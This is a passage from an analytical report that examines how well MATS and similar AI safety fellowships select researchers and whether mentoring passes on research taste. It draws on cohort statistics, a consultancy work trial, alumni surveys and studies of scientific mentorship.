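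The streams' choices are also only forecasts. To find out whether anyone can spot good researchers, MATS has to compare its forecasts with what fellows did later.

### The coding test predicts admission, but not mentors' ratings

Applicants to three earlier cohorts took the same commercial coding test, made by CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with admission decisions and mentors' later ratings.

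For admission, MATS uses AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For the ratings, MATS uses a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if there is no relationship.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both scores |
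|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

The test predicts admission, as expected, because MATS used the scores when choosing fellows. But among the fellows, those with higher scores did not get better ratings. Across the three cohorts combined, the correlation between scores and ratings is about −0.09 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.23 to +0.05), so a strong positive relationship among fellows is unlikely.

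MATS concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight. That may be right, but the data can't show that coding ability is unimportant, because they include only people MATS admitted. Applicants with weak coding scores usually needed another strength to get in, such as deep knowledge of AI safety, while those with excellent scores could get in with less of it. Coding and other strengths can therefore be negatively correlated among fellows even if they are unrelated among all applicants. The ratings fit this explanation. Learning to code probably doesn't make people care less about AI safety, yet fellows with higher coding scores got lower marks for "mission alignment" in all three cohorts, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14.

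### Why selection can matter even when scores predict little

The more general problem is *range restriction*. If a programme admits only people with high scores, the fellows' scores are all similar, and the small differences between them predict very little. The score may still have separated the fellows well from everyone else.

Suppose that across all applicants a score has a correlation R with how well people would do as researchers. A programme then admits only those with the highest scores. Under standard assumptions, the correlation among the people it admits is

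r = Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²)

where u is the spread of scores among those admitted, divided by the spread among all applicants. If scores follow a bell curve and the programme takes the top 5.7%, as MATS did in summer 2026, u is about 0.38.

The table shows the average fellow's head start under the same assumptions, meaning how much better they would do than the average applicant without any training. The head start is in standard deviations, and a value of 1 puts the average fellow ahead of about 84% of applicants.

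| Correlation among all applicants | Correlation among fellows | Variation explained among fellows | Fellows' head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.6% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 5% | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 12% | 1.4 |

In the middle row, the score explains only 5% of the differences between fellows, yet the fellows have a large advantage that the programme did not create. Selection can therefore have a large effect even when the score predicts poorly within a cohort, so poor prediction is not evidence that the training must explain alumni success.

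MATS doesn't select on a single score, so the real figures will differ, but its data show the same pattern. In MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the application score's AUC for predicting which Empirical applicants the streams will rank is 0.82 in the whole pool, but only 0.68 among those who reached the streams. The higher figure overstates the score's accuracy because streams had almost no chance to rank the people whom the score had already removed, while 0.68 understates it by leaving out the weakest applicants, who are the easiest to identify.

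The same difficulty affects the only comparison with a test that MATS did not design. In summer 2026 the megastream's organisers gave some applicants a five-hour take-home test in research engineering. Among the 87 who completed it, MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* finds a correlation of 0.05 between application and test scores (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26). All 87 had already passed several rounds, so the correlation in the full pool would probably be higher. Even so, an employer choosing among the finalists would have picked quite different people using the application score than using the work test.

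### What else predicts mentors' ratings

MATS also tried to predict ratings from education, experience and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. Together these features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings across the three cohorts, in samples of 57, 67 and 55 fellows.

These figures are too high because MATS measured each model's fit on the same people it fitted the model to, and with so few fellows, some of that fit is luck. If MATS used every feature it lists, the model for the first of these cohorts had five features and the other two had nine. Random numbers in place of those features would then have explained about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation on average. The usual correction leaves roughly 0%, 23% and 12%, so the first cohort's 8% is no better than chance, but the other two figures probably reflect a real relationship.

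Reviewers' judgements seem to account for much of alumni success. In MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, four scores from the earlier review process explained 16% of the variation in success in one cohort and 18% in another. A language model's count of each applicant's skills at three levels of experience explained 5% and 6%, which is barely better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer process, since MATS didn't apply its full 2026 rubric to the old applications.

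In the ninth cohort, fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation had ratings 0.33 points higher on average than those without one, according to MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning had ratings 0.49 points lower. This is one cohort of 86 people, and applicants without friends in AI safety may have needed an academic reference to get in, so the result is not enough to conclude that academic training is a disadvantage. Once MATS took reviewers' scores into account, having an AI safety referee did not help predict ratings.

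### Mentors' ratings are a poor yardstick

Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* tests whether these ratings measure different things. The largest common factor would explain about 25% of the variation if the four ratings were unrelated, and all of it if they were identical. In four cohorts it explained 62%, 60%, 66% and 69%.

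MATS attributes the correlation between a mentor's ratings of a fellow to a *halo effect*, where the mentor's overall impression influences every rating. A mentor who is pleased with a fellow's experiments might also give high marks for mission alignment without thinking much about it. But the ratings would also be correlated if good fellows were good at most things. To separate these explanations, MATS would need ratings from a second person who had seen the work but did not know the mentor's opinion.

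Noise in mentors' ratings makes every predictor of them look worse. If half of the variation in ratings came from the mentor's mood, standards or luck with the project, a perfect measure of a fellow's ability could explain at most 50% of the variation. An application that explained 25% would then be doing half as well as a perfect measure. MATS hasn't published the reliability of its ratings, so outsiders can't make this correction.

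Mentors' ratings are also a bad way to compare cohorts. The average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four cohorts, even as MATS grew and began to centralise its selection. MATS suggests that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection process does. But mentors may be comparing fellows with the last few they worked with, in which case the average would stay near 7 even if every fellow became much better.

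### Past publications predict future ones

Publication is an outcome that doesn't depend on one mentor's opinion, and in four cohorts MATS could use application data to predict which fellows would later publish, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78. Where reviewers had scored applicants' publication records, that score was the strongest predictor. This is direct evidence of a selection effect, since some fellows who publish after MATS were already publishing before it.

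The evidence is weak, though. One of the models covers only 21 people and could fit them well by chance. The confidence intervals are also wide, with the AUC for the sixth cohort ranging from 0.54 to 0.88. In three of the four cohorts, the models leave out everyone who went on to the extension, and those fellows published more often. The models also can't show how much a fellow with a strong record gained from MATS, because they count someone who published three papers instead of one because of the program the same as someone who would have published just as much without it.

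### Experienced researchers misjudge newcomers too

Having an expert meet the candidates may not fix the problems with forms and tests. Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, argues that even expert impressions are unreliable. The post's most useful evidence comes from an anonymous senior researcher, who listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already wanted to work on AI safety. The researcher scored each out of 10 for how promising they had seemed then and how promising they seemed now.

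The average change was 0.05 points, so the first impressions were neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37. Most scores were between 5 and 8, so a typical change was almost half the range the researcher normally used. The two people who now seemed most promising had first seemed to the researcher "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The researcher guessed the first scores years later, having not written them down at the time. Knowing how someone's career turned out probably pulls such a guess towards the current score, so the real changes may have been larger. A change doesn't necessarily mean the first impression was wrong, though, because people improve at different rates. The first scores also came from single meetings, while an employer can interview someone several times.

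Longer trials also have problems. Beth Barnes, who was then running the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, told Chan that she had felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after extended work trials. Employers usually want to know how fast someone will improve, which is harder to judge than what they can already do. Barnes also thought that candidates' results depended heavily on how much attention she gave them and whether they worked from the office.

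Chan and Barnes both describe early rejections. OpenAI twice turned Chan down for an internship without an interview, and Barnes never got an interview for an internship at a big technology company. These stories show that selectors miss good people, but not how often, because rejected people who never became researchers are much less likely to appear in such a post.

### What happened when a study tried hiring instead

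A study of consultancies is the nearest thing to a test of hiring without a fellowship. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked at firms that sell technical machine-learning research and estimated how many of their employees could already do it. They identified 403 firms with about 3.3 million employees, and estimated that 1,121 of these employees were qualified, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165.

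Finding those people from their résumés would be hard. The best method in the study combined keyword searches with the judgements of three language models. In a test set, it correctly identified 79% of the qualified people and wrongly accepted about 7% of the others. The researchers assumed that only about one employee in 1,000 at the largest firms was qualified. At that rate, about 99 of every 100 people the method accepted would be unqualified. At small specialist firms, where they assumed that one employee in ten was qualified, just over half of those accepted would be qualified.

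The researchers also ran a work trial. They approached 97 companies, more than half of which were not among the 403 consultancies. Twenty applied, and eight took part in July and August 2025. Each company had three days, with the equivalent of two people working full-time, to implement a method of *unlearning*, which removes particular knowledge from a model, in an existing codebase. Two companies worked for free, and the rest charged their normal rates of $45 to $350 an hour.

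Two machine-learning researchers graded each submission. Technical correctness made up 40% of the score, experimental rigour 25%, code quality 15% and communication 15%, with up to 10% more for innovation. A score above 70% earned a recommendation for AI safety work, and one between 50% and 70% earned a conditional recommendation.

| Who did the task | No recommendation | Conditional | Recommended |
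|---|---|---|---|
| Eight companies | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5, eight runs | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, eight runs | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The three recommended companies all scored above 90%, while the AI coding agents scored between 30% and 40%. Most of them wrote a reasonable version of the method, but few ran it to completion and none ran the final evaluation. Both models date from August 2025 and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the comparison is a poor guide to what agents could do on this task in late 2026.

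The trial shows that a funder can buy very good technical work from people who have never done an alignment fellowship. That work could cost less than a fellowship or much more. A MATS fellow works 480 hours in 12 weeks, and the same hours at the companies' rates would cost between $21,600 and $168,000, excluding compute. MATS spends $27,000 on each fellow's stipend and compute, plus housing and other support.

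The eight consultancies had already passed an application process, so their results don't show that five in eight consultancies in general are good enough. Even among companies like them, the 95% confidence interval for the share that are good enough runs from 24% to 91%. Schons and colleagues did not give the task to any MATS fellows or other researchers, so the trial can't show whether a 90% score is better than a typical fellow's. The trial also tested teams, which companies could staff with their best people.

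Three days is long enough to see whether a team can carry out a plan, but too short to show whether they would choose a worthwhile problem, abandon a bad idea after a month, or become better researchers over a year. The trial was meant to lead to two-month alignment projects, which would have been a better test, but the study doesn't report any results from them.

Even the highly competent companies preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the research goals and take responsibility for the direction. Hiring these companies would therefore still take up some of a senior researcher's scarce time. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that a lack of senior people to supervise junior staff was driving "hyper-selective hiring". Schons and colleagues didn't measure how much supervision each company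 would need, so it is unclear whether a senior researcher would achieve more by directing consultants or by mentoring fellows.

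## Whether mentoring passes on research taste

In the consultancy trial, outside companies could carry out a research plan but preferred someone else to set the direction. Defenders of fellowships think newcomers can learn to set a good direction by working with a mentor, and that funding salaries alone won't teach them this.

### What research taste is

Neel Nanda defines research taste as the intuitions and judgement that guide a researcher's decisions when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. Choosing a problem is the best-known example. A researcher also needs taste to decide whether an odd result deserves another week of work, which experiment would distinguish between two explanations, and which finding should be at the centre of a paper.

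Nanda describes research taste as partly gut feeling and partly explicit knowledge, such as how language models work and what other people have tried. He also includes conviction, which keeps researchers going after setbacks, but warns that people usually become confident well before their intuitions become accurate.

People learn to choose problems and to choose experiments at very different speeds, so the two skills are worth separating. Suppose a fellow wants to spend three months building a fuller dictionary of a model's features. The mentor asks what anyone would do with it, and the fellow says it might help to detect lies. The mentor replies that a simple classifier might do that just as well, and suggests comparing the two before building anything bigger. This advice is about which problem to choose, and it could take years to find out whether it was good, since the fuller dictionary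 might have turned out to be useful for something else.

Suppose the fellow trains the simple classifier, finds that it separates a model's lies from its honest answers 95% of the time, and wants to try it on a larger model. The mentor notices that the model lied only when the prompt told it to, so the classifier may be detecting the instruction rather than the lie. The mentor suggests telling the model to lie about one question and then asking it another that it should answer honestly. If the classifier labels the honest answer a lie, it is probably responding to the instruction. The mentor has corrected the fellow's choice of experiment, and the fellow can find out the same afternoon whether the mentor was right.

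Nanda compares learning research taste to training a neural network, where the main difficulty is a shortage of data. A researcher may learn within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but can take months to learn whether a research idea was good. A mentor can supply the answers sooner. Nanda advises newcomers to predict their mentor's answer before asking, examine any difference, and paraphrase the mentor's reasoning until they have it right.

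A fellowship gives far more practice at choosing experiments than at choosing problems. A fellow who meets a mentor for an hour a week and discusses five decisions each time will get feedback on 60 decisions in 12 weeks. Perhaps one or two of these will concern the choice of project, and the fellowship will probably end before anyone knows whether that choice was good. Nanda expects taste in problems to develop slowly, and thinks it is normal for newcomers to rely on a mentor or an established research direction at first.

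### The argument for mentoring

The case that mentoring provides something hiring cannot rests on three premises:

1. Alignment researchers get slow feedback on their most important choices, or none at all.
2. They therefore learn good judgement mainly through contact with someone who already has it.
3. A salary buys a newcomer's time and skill, but not that contact.

Feedback is slow on the questions that matter most. Nobody can yet check whether a safety method will work on a system much more capable than today's. But many everyday research decisions get quick feedback. Cunningham and colleagues could train a sparse autoencoder in under an hour, so they could learn a lot about designing experiments from their own mistakes.

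Slow feedback also creates a problem for the argument, because mentors had to learn under the same conditions. If nobody can tell good strategic judgement from bad, it is unclear how mentors acquired theirs or how anyone knows they have it. The argument works best for decisions whose results take months or a few years to appear. A mentor may have seen dozens of projects succeed or fail, while a newcomer has seen none, so the mentor can probably teach a fellow which projects are likely to give a clear answer. It is harder to teach which answers will help with much more powerful AI, since mentors haven't found out either.

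For example, someone who had adopted the priorities of Nanda's team a few years ago would have learned to aim for full reverse-engineering, which the team later gave up. But they might also have learned how to notice when a research direction isn't working.

People can learn judgement faster with a mentor, and some perhaps much faster, but they can also learn it in other ways, so the premise that they learn it mainly from someone who already has it is too strong. Nanda thinks a mentor is perhaps the best way to speed up the process, but he also recommends keeping a research log, writing down predictions, reviewing finished projects and arguing with peers. A person working alone on a grant can do most of this. They can also read papers critically, although papers are a biased sample because researchers rarely publish their failures. A mentor who remembers those failures can tell them about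 them.

The claim that a salary doesn't provide contact with senior researchers is the weakest of the three. It is true of a grant to work independently, but a junior researcher who joins a good team gets both. At one hour a week, they would get about 50 hours of a senior researcher's attention in a year, compared with 12 in the main MATS programme, and probably many informal conversations too. If contact is what matters, that supports hiring people into strong teams as much as running fellowships.

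Fellowships still make mentoring cheaper and easier to arrange than hiring does. A senior researcher can take on a fellow for 12 weeks without finding a permanent salary or committing to a hire, even if the fellow will end up working elsewhere. This doesn't show that hiring can't provide the same mentoring.

Nanda thinks it is difficult to avoid teaching research taste by hiring someone who developed it in another field, because taste often transfers poorly and can bring unhelpful habits. For example, someone from a field with reliable standard methods might trust an interpretability result too quickly.

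### Yudkowsky's claim about paying geniuses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had by then worked on AI risk for about two decades, made a stronger claim about hiring in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that a funder who offered $5 million each to "legible geniuses" in other fields could not count on getting excellent alignment research in return. By "legible" geniuses he meant people with impressive achievements in fields where it is quick and easy to tell good results from bad.

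Yudkowsky says that a funder shouldn't expect people with proven talent to do great alignment work for money, not that they never can. He also concedes that very talented people have better odds than someone picked at random, especially if they are in their twenties, genuinely interested and have done the reading. Fellowships mostly look for people like this, so his remark is not an objection to their choice of applicants.

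He doubts the geniuses because they might do worse without quick feedback, and because they chose fields where their talent would be easy to see, which may not be where people most needed it. He also thinks most of them probably lack the ability he has in mind, since it is rare. He thinks they couldn't tell good alignment work from bad, and that funders couldn't either unless he evaluated everything for them.

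Yudkowsky's argument, if correct, also casts doubt on mentoring. He writes that the field as a whole has no way to recognise real progress, and that its researchers mostly choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. The ability he values most is noticing fatal difficulties without anyone pointing them out, and he says he does not know how to train others to do this. He also says he tried very hard to replace himself and failed. He agrees with the defenders of fellowships that money doesn't buy judgement, but he gives no reason to think that mentors can pass it on.

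His failure to train a successor is only weak evidence. He doesn't describe what he tried, and other people may be better teachers or may be trying to teach something easier. His standard is also hard to apply to a fellow, since pointing out difficulties is a large part of a mentor's job. A fairer test would be whether former fellows notice problems their mentors missed.

Yudkowsky would have a little more hope in a promise to pay people large sums after they produce good work. Nobody would have to predict who will do well, and a finished result is usually easier to judge than a person's potential. But someone would still have to recognise the good work, and he says hardly anyone can do that.

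Money can also fail to attract researchers who aren't interested in the problem. In an online discussion about recruiting for alignment, one participant wrote that advisers always said people at the level of the mathematician Terence Tao wouldn't work for pay on problems that didn't interest them, and that paying university professors hadn't worked particularly well either. If so, lack of interest is as much an obstacle as lack of taste. Fellowships avoid this obstacle by choosing from people interested enough to apply, which is a benefit of selection rather than mentoring.

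### What if the mentors are wrong?

Mentors with poor judgement pass on their mistakes. An open letter to MATS's organisers raised a version of this worry before the summer 2023 cohort. It argued that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at philosophy of science and research strategy, because the field has no agreed methods. University students are supposed to absorb these skills from their supervisors, which depends on how good the supervisor is, and fellows have only a few months to do it instead of several years. The letter's author found only two seminars from the previous cohort that touched on the subject, a debate on how much to invest in interpretability and a session on technical writing. The letter therefore called for teaching these skills directly.

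Ryan Kidd answered that MATS had already run several workshops on research strategy in winter 2022–23, and that its staff had helped fellows individually with strategy. MATS planned more workshops, including some on originality. The letter's author replied that MATS seemed to be doing most of what the letter suggested, although outsiders hadn't been able to see it.

Kidd's answer shows that fellows don't depend entirely on one mentor, which makes them less likely to copy one person's mistakes. It doesn't show that the workshops improved anyone's judgement. He also wrote that mentors have the final say on matters such as which projects they offer and how they mentor, so a workshop may have little influence on a fellow whose mentor disagrees with it.

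Another participant in the discussion said that fellows often took their projects from Nanda's published list of open problems, mainly to build their skills. This is fine as training, since science students also spend years on practice problems that no serious researcher would work on. But a fellow who picks a problem from an expert's list gets less practice at finding problems.

Much therefore depends on how MATS chooses its mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor. Together they wanted about 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take 80. MATS listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30, and ended up with 12, who came from safety non-profits, safety teams at AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers.

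The advisers rated the applicants, mostly in their own research areas. The median applicant had four ratings, and all but one applicant had at least three. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted anyone who averaged at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some with averages between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it thought its advisers might share biases. In neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialists' ratings. When deciding how many fellows a returning mentor should get, it also considered ratings from previous fellows and research managers.

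MATS calls this a "chain of trust". Advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. The process is sensible because MATS staff can't be experts in every branch of alignment, and the extra places for lower-rated mentors help guard against uniformity. But this selection process mostly measures reputation. MATS has not described any step that checks whether the research directions a mentor chose in the past turned out well, or whether the mentor's former fellows have better judgement than other people. If most advisers overrate a line of research, they will tend to approve mentors who overrate it too.

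Outsiders also can't check the process, because MATS published the advisers' fields and types of employer but not their names. One reader objected that people learn very little from such statistics and would need names to decide whether to trust the advisers.

Mentors can pass on their mistakes, which is a reason to fund some people who work outside the usual groups. It isn't a reason to prefer hiring, because employers can pass on mistakes in the same way. Refine, another early programme, looked for people who could develop radically different research agendas of their own, something MATS did not emphasise. People working this way are less likely to inherit a senior researcher's mistakes, but they get less help avoiding their own.

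### The 2026 taste test

For summer 2026, MATS tried to measure research taste directly. Many streams in the Empirical track asked applicants to take a two-part written test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. The test gave a final score and a grade. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports the results.

| Grade | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
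|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Cheated | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

Across all 393 people who took the test, test scores predicted who would be ranked with an AUC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.69). The main application score had an AUC of 0.62 for the same people, so neither score was a very accurate predictor.

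The correlation between the two scores was only 0.03, so they measured almost entirely different things. The taste score can't be pure noise, because MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* gives a correlation of 0.64 between the test's two parts. Using both scores should therefore work better than using either alone. If both follow bell curves, the combined AUC would be about 0.68.

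It is less clear that the test measures taste. People who write clearly or argue well might do well on both parts without being any better at choosing research. The AUC also shows only that mentors liked the high scorers, and some mentors had probably seen the scores. MATS says that streams disregarded high scores when there was evidence of cheating, which required access to the scores. So the test probably predicted the rankings partly because mentors used the scores to make them.

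The applicants who took the test were also stronger, as a group, than those who did not. Streams ranked 26% of them, compared with 11% of the other Empirical applicants who reached the streams. The AUC might be different if everyone had taken the test.

The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored, on average, about as well as the top group. An AI tool could apparently write an answer that looked to graders like excellent taste, so graders may no longer learn much about an applicant from a test taken at home. Including these 24 people probably lowered the AUC a little, because most of them had high scores and few were ranked.

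Applicants took the test before the programme began, so the results are not evidence that mentoring improves taste. The results might help MATS select people who already have it.

### A before-and-after test

MATS could find out much more by testing fellows again at the end. It would need two equally hard versions of the test, with half the fellows taking each version first. Otherwise, higher scores on an easier second version could be mistaken for improvement. Fellows would take both versions under supervision, without AI tools, and the graders would not know which answers came from the start of the programme.

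The fellows' scores might rise simply because they had spent three months doing research. To measure what mentoring adds, MATS would have to compare them with similar people who did paid research for the same period without a mentor. It could also check whether fellows who had three hours a week with their mentor improved more than those who had one hour, although keen fellows might seek more of their mentor's time.

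The cohort is large enough for this comparison. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 people in a comparison group took both versions of the test, and their first and second scores correlated at 0.64, as the two parts of the existing test do. MATS would then have an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly 3 points. For comparison, the applicants whom streams ranked in 2026 scored about 4 points higher on average than those they did not rank.

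Deciding which answers are right is harder. If mentors grade the test, fellows can raise their scores by learning what mentors like to hear. A better test would use real projects whose results are known but unpublished. Fellows would read each proposal and predict which experiments would give a clear answer and which result would replicate. MATS could collect such projects, including failed ones, from its alumni.

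It could also include questions on which mentors disagree. If fellows move towards their own mentor's answer whether or not it turns out to be correct, they are learning to imitate the mentor. If they move towards the correct answer even when their mentor was wrong, their judgement has improved.

Predictions about experiments would mostly test the quicker, more technical side of taste. Testing how well someone chooses problems takes longer, and the available measures are poor. Researchers tried to measure this kind of taste in language models by asking them to predict which of 38 reinforcement learning papers from early 2024 would gain citations fastest. The models did badly, but the researchers had no human scores for comparison and acknowledged that citations are a flawed measure of a paper's value. Citations would be especially misleading for alignment, since a popular paper need not make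 AI any safer.

MATS does not seem to be collecting even a simple version of this evidence. It used to ask mentors to rate each fellow's research taste, but none of the four ratings in its recent data is for taste. Asking mentors for that rating again, at both the start and the end of the fellowship, would be an easy first step.

### What alumni say helped them

The 2025 alumni survey is the most direct evidence of what fellows think they gained. MATS asked how the programme had affected them.

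| What helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill ranks first, contrary to the written conclusion, but it leads the résumé by only two people, so the order may not mean much.

"Research or technical skill" could mean better taste, but it could also mean learning to run experiments on a large model. The survey doesn't distinguish the two. It also doesn't distinguish between what fellows learned from their mentor and what they learned by doing the work, so someone with a grant and no mentor might have given the same answer.

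The 21 people who named a reference show another way a mentor can help. A well-known researcher who has worked with someone for three months can tell an employer things that an application doesn't show. This helps the fellow and may help employers choose better. But a reference helps even if the fellow's judgement hasn't changed, so career success after a fellowship is poor evidence that mentoring passes on taste.

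At most 32 of the 106 respondents in the analysis, or 30%, named skill. Some may have left the question blank, so the share among those who answered may be higher. A better survey would ask alumni to describe a decision they now make differently because of their mentor. A specific answer, such as abandoning a project after a simple comparison, would be much more informative than a ticked box.

### Mentoring in other sciences

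Researchers have studied mentoring for much longer in other fields, with mixed results. A meta-analysis of 166 studies found that people with a mentor did slightly better than those without one, according to *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence*. The correlation was 0.14 for motivation and 0.19 for academic success, which means mentoring accounts for less than 4% of the differences in success. But the studies cover many kinds of mentoring, most of which probably had little in common with doing research under an expert.

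In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) studied research training specifically, tracing 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics who had published between 1960 and 2017. Strong students tend to choose strong supervisors, so a simple comparison would confuse teaching with selection. To reduce this problem, Ma and colleagues matched mentors who would later win a scientific prize with mentors who would not. Until the year of the prize, the matched mentors were similar on 11 characteristics, including field, publications, citations, number of students and university rank.

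They then compared the protégés. For the future prizewinners, they counted only protégés who had graduated before the prize, so the prize could not have influenced their choice of supervisor.

| Protégé's achievement | How many times as likely, before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Elected to the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
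| Both of these, and in the top 25% for citations | 5.4 | 1.5 |

The adjusted figures come from a regression that controls for factors such as the protégé's citations and number of co-authors. They are safer to quote but could be too low, because a good mentor may help a student write better-cited papers, and the regression removes that part of the benefit.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the future prizewinners passed on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people tend to learn face to face. Their examples include how to select a problem and frame a research question, which is very close to what Nanda means by taste. They did not measure this knowledge, and they offer it only as a possible explanation.

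They found that protégés did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers with that mentor. This fits the idea that mentors pass on research taste, since the opposite would be more likely if protégés had mainly inherited a promising topic. But the strongest students may simply be more independent, and would have left their mentor's topic and succeeded anyway.

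The matching can't rule out selection. A student with good taste might choose a supervisor because they recognized the importance of the supervisor's work years before a prize committee did. The student would then succeed partly because of taste they already had. Ma and colleagues found that the two groups of protégés got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests that employers saw them as equally promising. But early promise is hard to judge, and employers could also have missed a difference in taste. A prizewinner can also nominate former students for prizes and introduce them to people who award them.

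*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) studies teaching in a way that depends much less on students' choices. After taking power in 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors from German universities. The paper compares mathematics departments that lost professors with those that did not. About 18% of all mathematics professors lost their posts in 1933–34, but Göttingen lost almost 60% of its mathematicians and some departments lost none. Students did not cause these losses, so a later difference between the departments is better evidence of an effect of teaching.

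The study covers 690 people who received doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger estimates that raising the average quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation, measured by citations of their work, made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. Overall, about 24% of the students published their dissertation in a top journal and 19% became full professors.

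These effects are large, and they are the strongest evidence here that being near good researchers can change a newcomer's career. They do not isolate the influence of one mentor, because when Göttingen's professors left, students also lost the lectures, other students and contacts that the department had provided.

Contacts may explain much of the effect. *Peer Effects in Science*, which also uses the Nazi dismissals, found that professors' productivity was affected by the quality of their co-authors but not by the quality of their local department. It attributes the contrast with PhD students to young researchers not yet having a professional network outside their own university. A fellowship in Berkeley or London could likewise help newcomers by introducing them to people, even if their taste stayed the same.

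Other studies suggest that the number of students a mentor has matters, as well as the mentor's quality. Ma and colleagues found that protégés did less well when their mentor had more students, perhaps because each one received less attention. In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) found that mathematicians who trained few students had protégés who went on to train 37% more students than expected. This measures how many people the protégés mentored, not how good their research was, but it is another reason not to assume that the mentors with the most students are the best. At MATS in winter 2024–25, the typical fellow shared a mentor with two others.

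A second mentor may be especially useful to someone changing fields. *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* describes a 2018 study of almost 19,000 researchers, in which postdoctoral mentors mattered more for later success than PhD supervisors. Researchers did best when they combined ideas from both. A physicist who comes to MATS after a PhD is in a similar position, bringing methods learned from a supervisor to a new mentor's problems. As with the other comparisons of mentors, though, the people who found a good second mentor may already have been the most promising.

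All of this research is about training much longer than a fellowship. Waldinger's students spent about three years on their dissertations, while the main MATS programme takes 12 weeks, so we shouldn't expect effects of the same size. Any effects might also take a long time to appear. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the protégés of future prizewinners had fewer citations than the others for about ten years after graduating, and then overtook them. The first MATS fellows began in the winter of 2021–22. If mentoring in alignment works on a similar timescale, its main effect on their research won't be visible until the early 2030s.

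## Estimates of what would have happened anyway

Funders setting budgets this year cannot wait until the 2030s to see how mentored researchers turn out, so they rely on estimates of what fellows would have done without the programme. Most of these estimates come from asking the fellows themselves, which is the weakest kind of evidence. One programme has also paid outsiders to judge what its fellows would have done, and one research organisation has built a model of research careers.

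### What fellows expected to be doing

At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. The most common answer, at 24% (about 15 people in a cohort of 63), was independent alignment research without a mentor. Another 21% (about 13) expected to work at a technology company on something other than alignment, 13% (about 8) to do independent alignment research with a mentor, and 13% (about 8) to take classes.

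If each fellow gave only one answer, 37% would have been doing independent alignment research anyway. MATS's instructions told fellows to pick one category, but according to its summary they could give several. If so, the two groups that make up the 37% may overlap, and the share could be as low as 24%. A few other fellows might also have been in the field, including one who would have applied to the Astra fellowship.

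Fellows answered before they knew how the programme would go, so gratitude probably didn't influence them much. But the question covers only one winter. An engineer who would have stayed in a software job until spring might have moved into alignment that summer, while someone working alone might have run out of money and given up. Some of the alternatives were also optimistic. One fellow expected to take a job at an AI lab but admitted this may not have been realistic.

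The 24% who would have worked without a mentor were already trying to do alignment research that winter, so MATS did not make them alignment researchers. It gave them mentors, colleagues and an office, but the survey did not measure how much these added.

### "Possibly" and "probably"

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Ryan Kidd of MATS quoted this figure in 2026 when discussing how much difference fellowships make. The 78% probably refers to the roughly 49 respondents who had published, which would make it about 38 people, because 78% of all 72 respondents would be 56, more than had published.

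Pooling the two answers makes the claim sound stronger than it is. An alumnus who thinks there was a 20% chance that a paper would never have existed can honestly answer "possibly". Suppose that "possibly" means a 25% chance on average and "probably" means 75%. MATS would then be responsible for about 20% of the publications if everyone in the 78% had chosen "possibly", and about 59% if everyone had chosen "probably", both lower than the headline figure.

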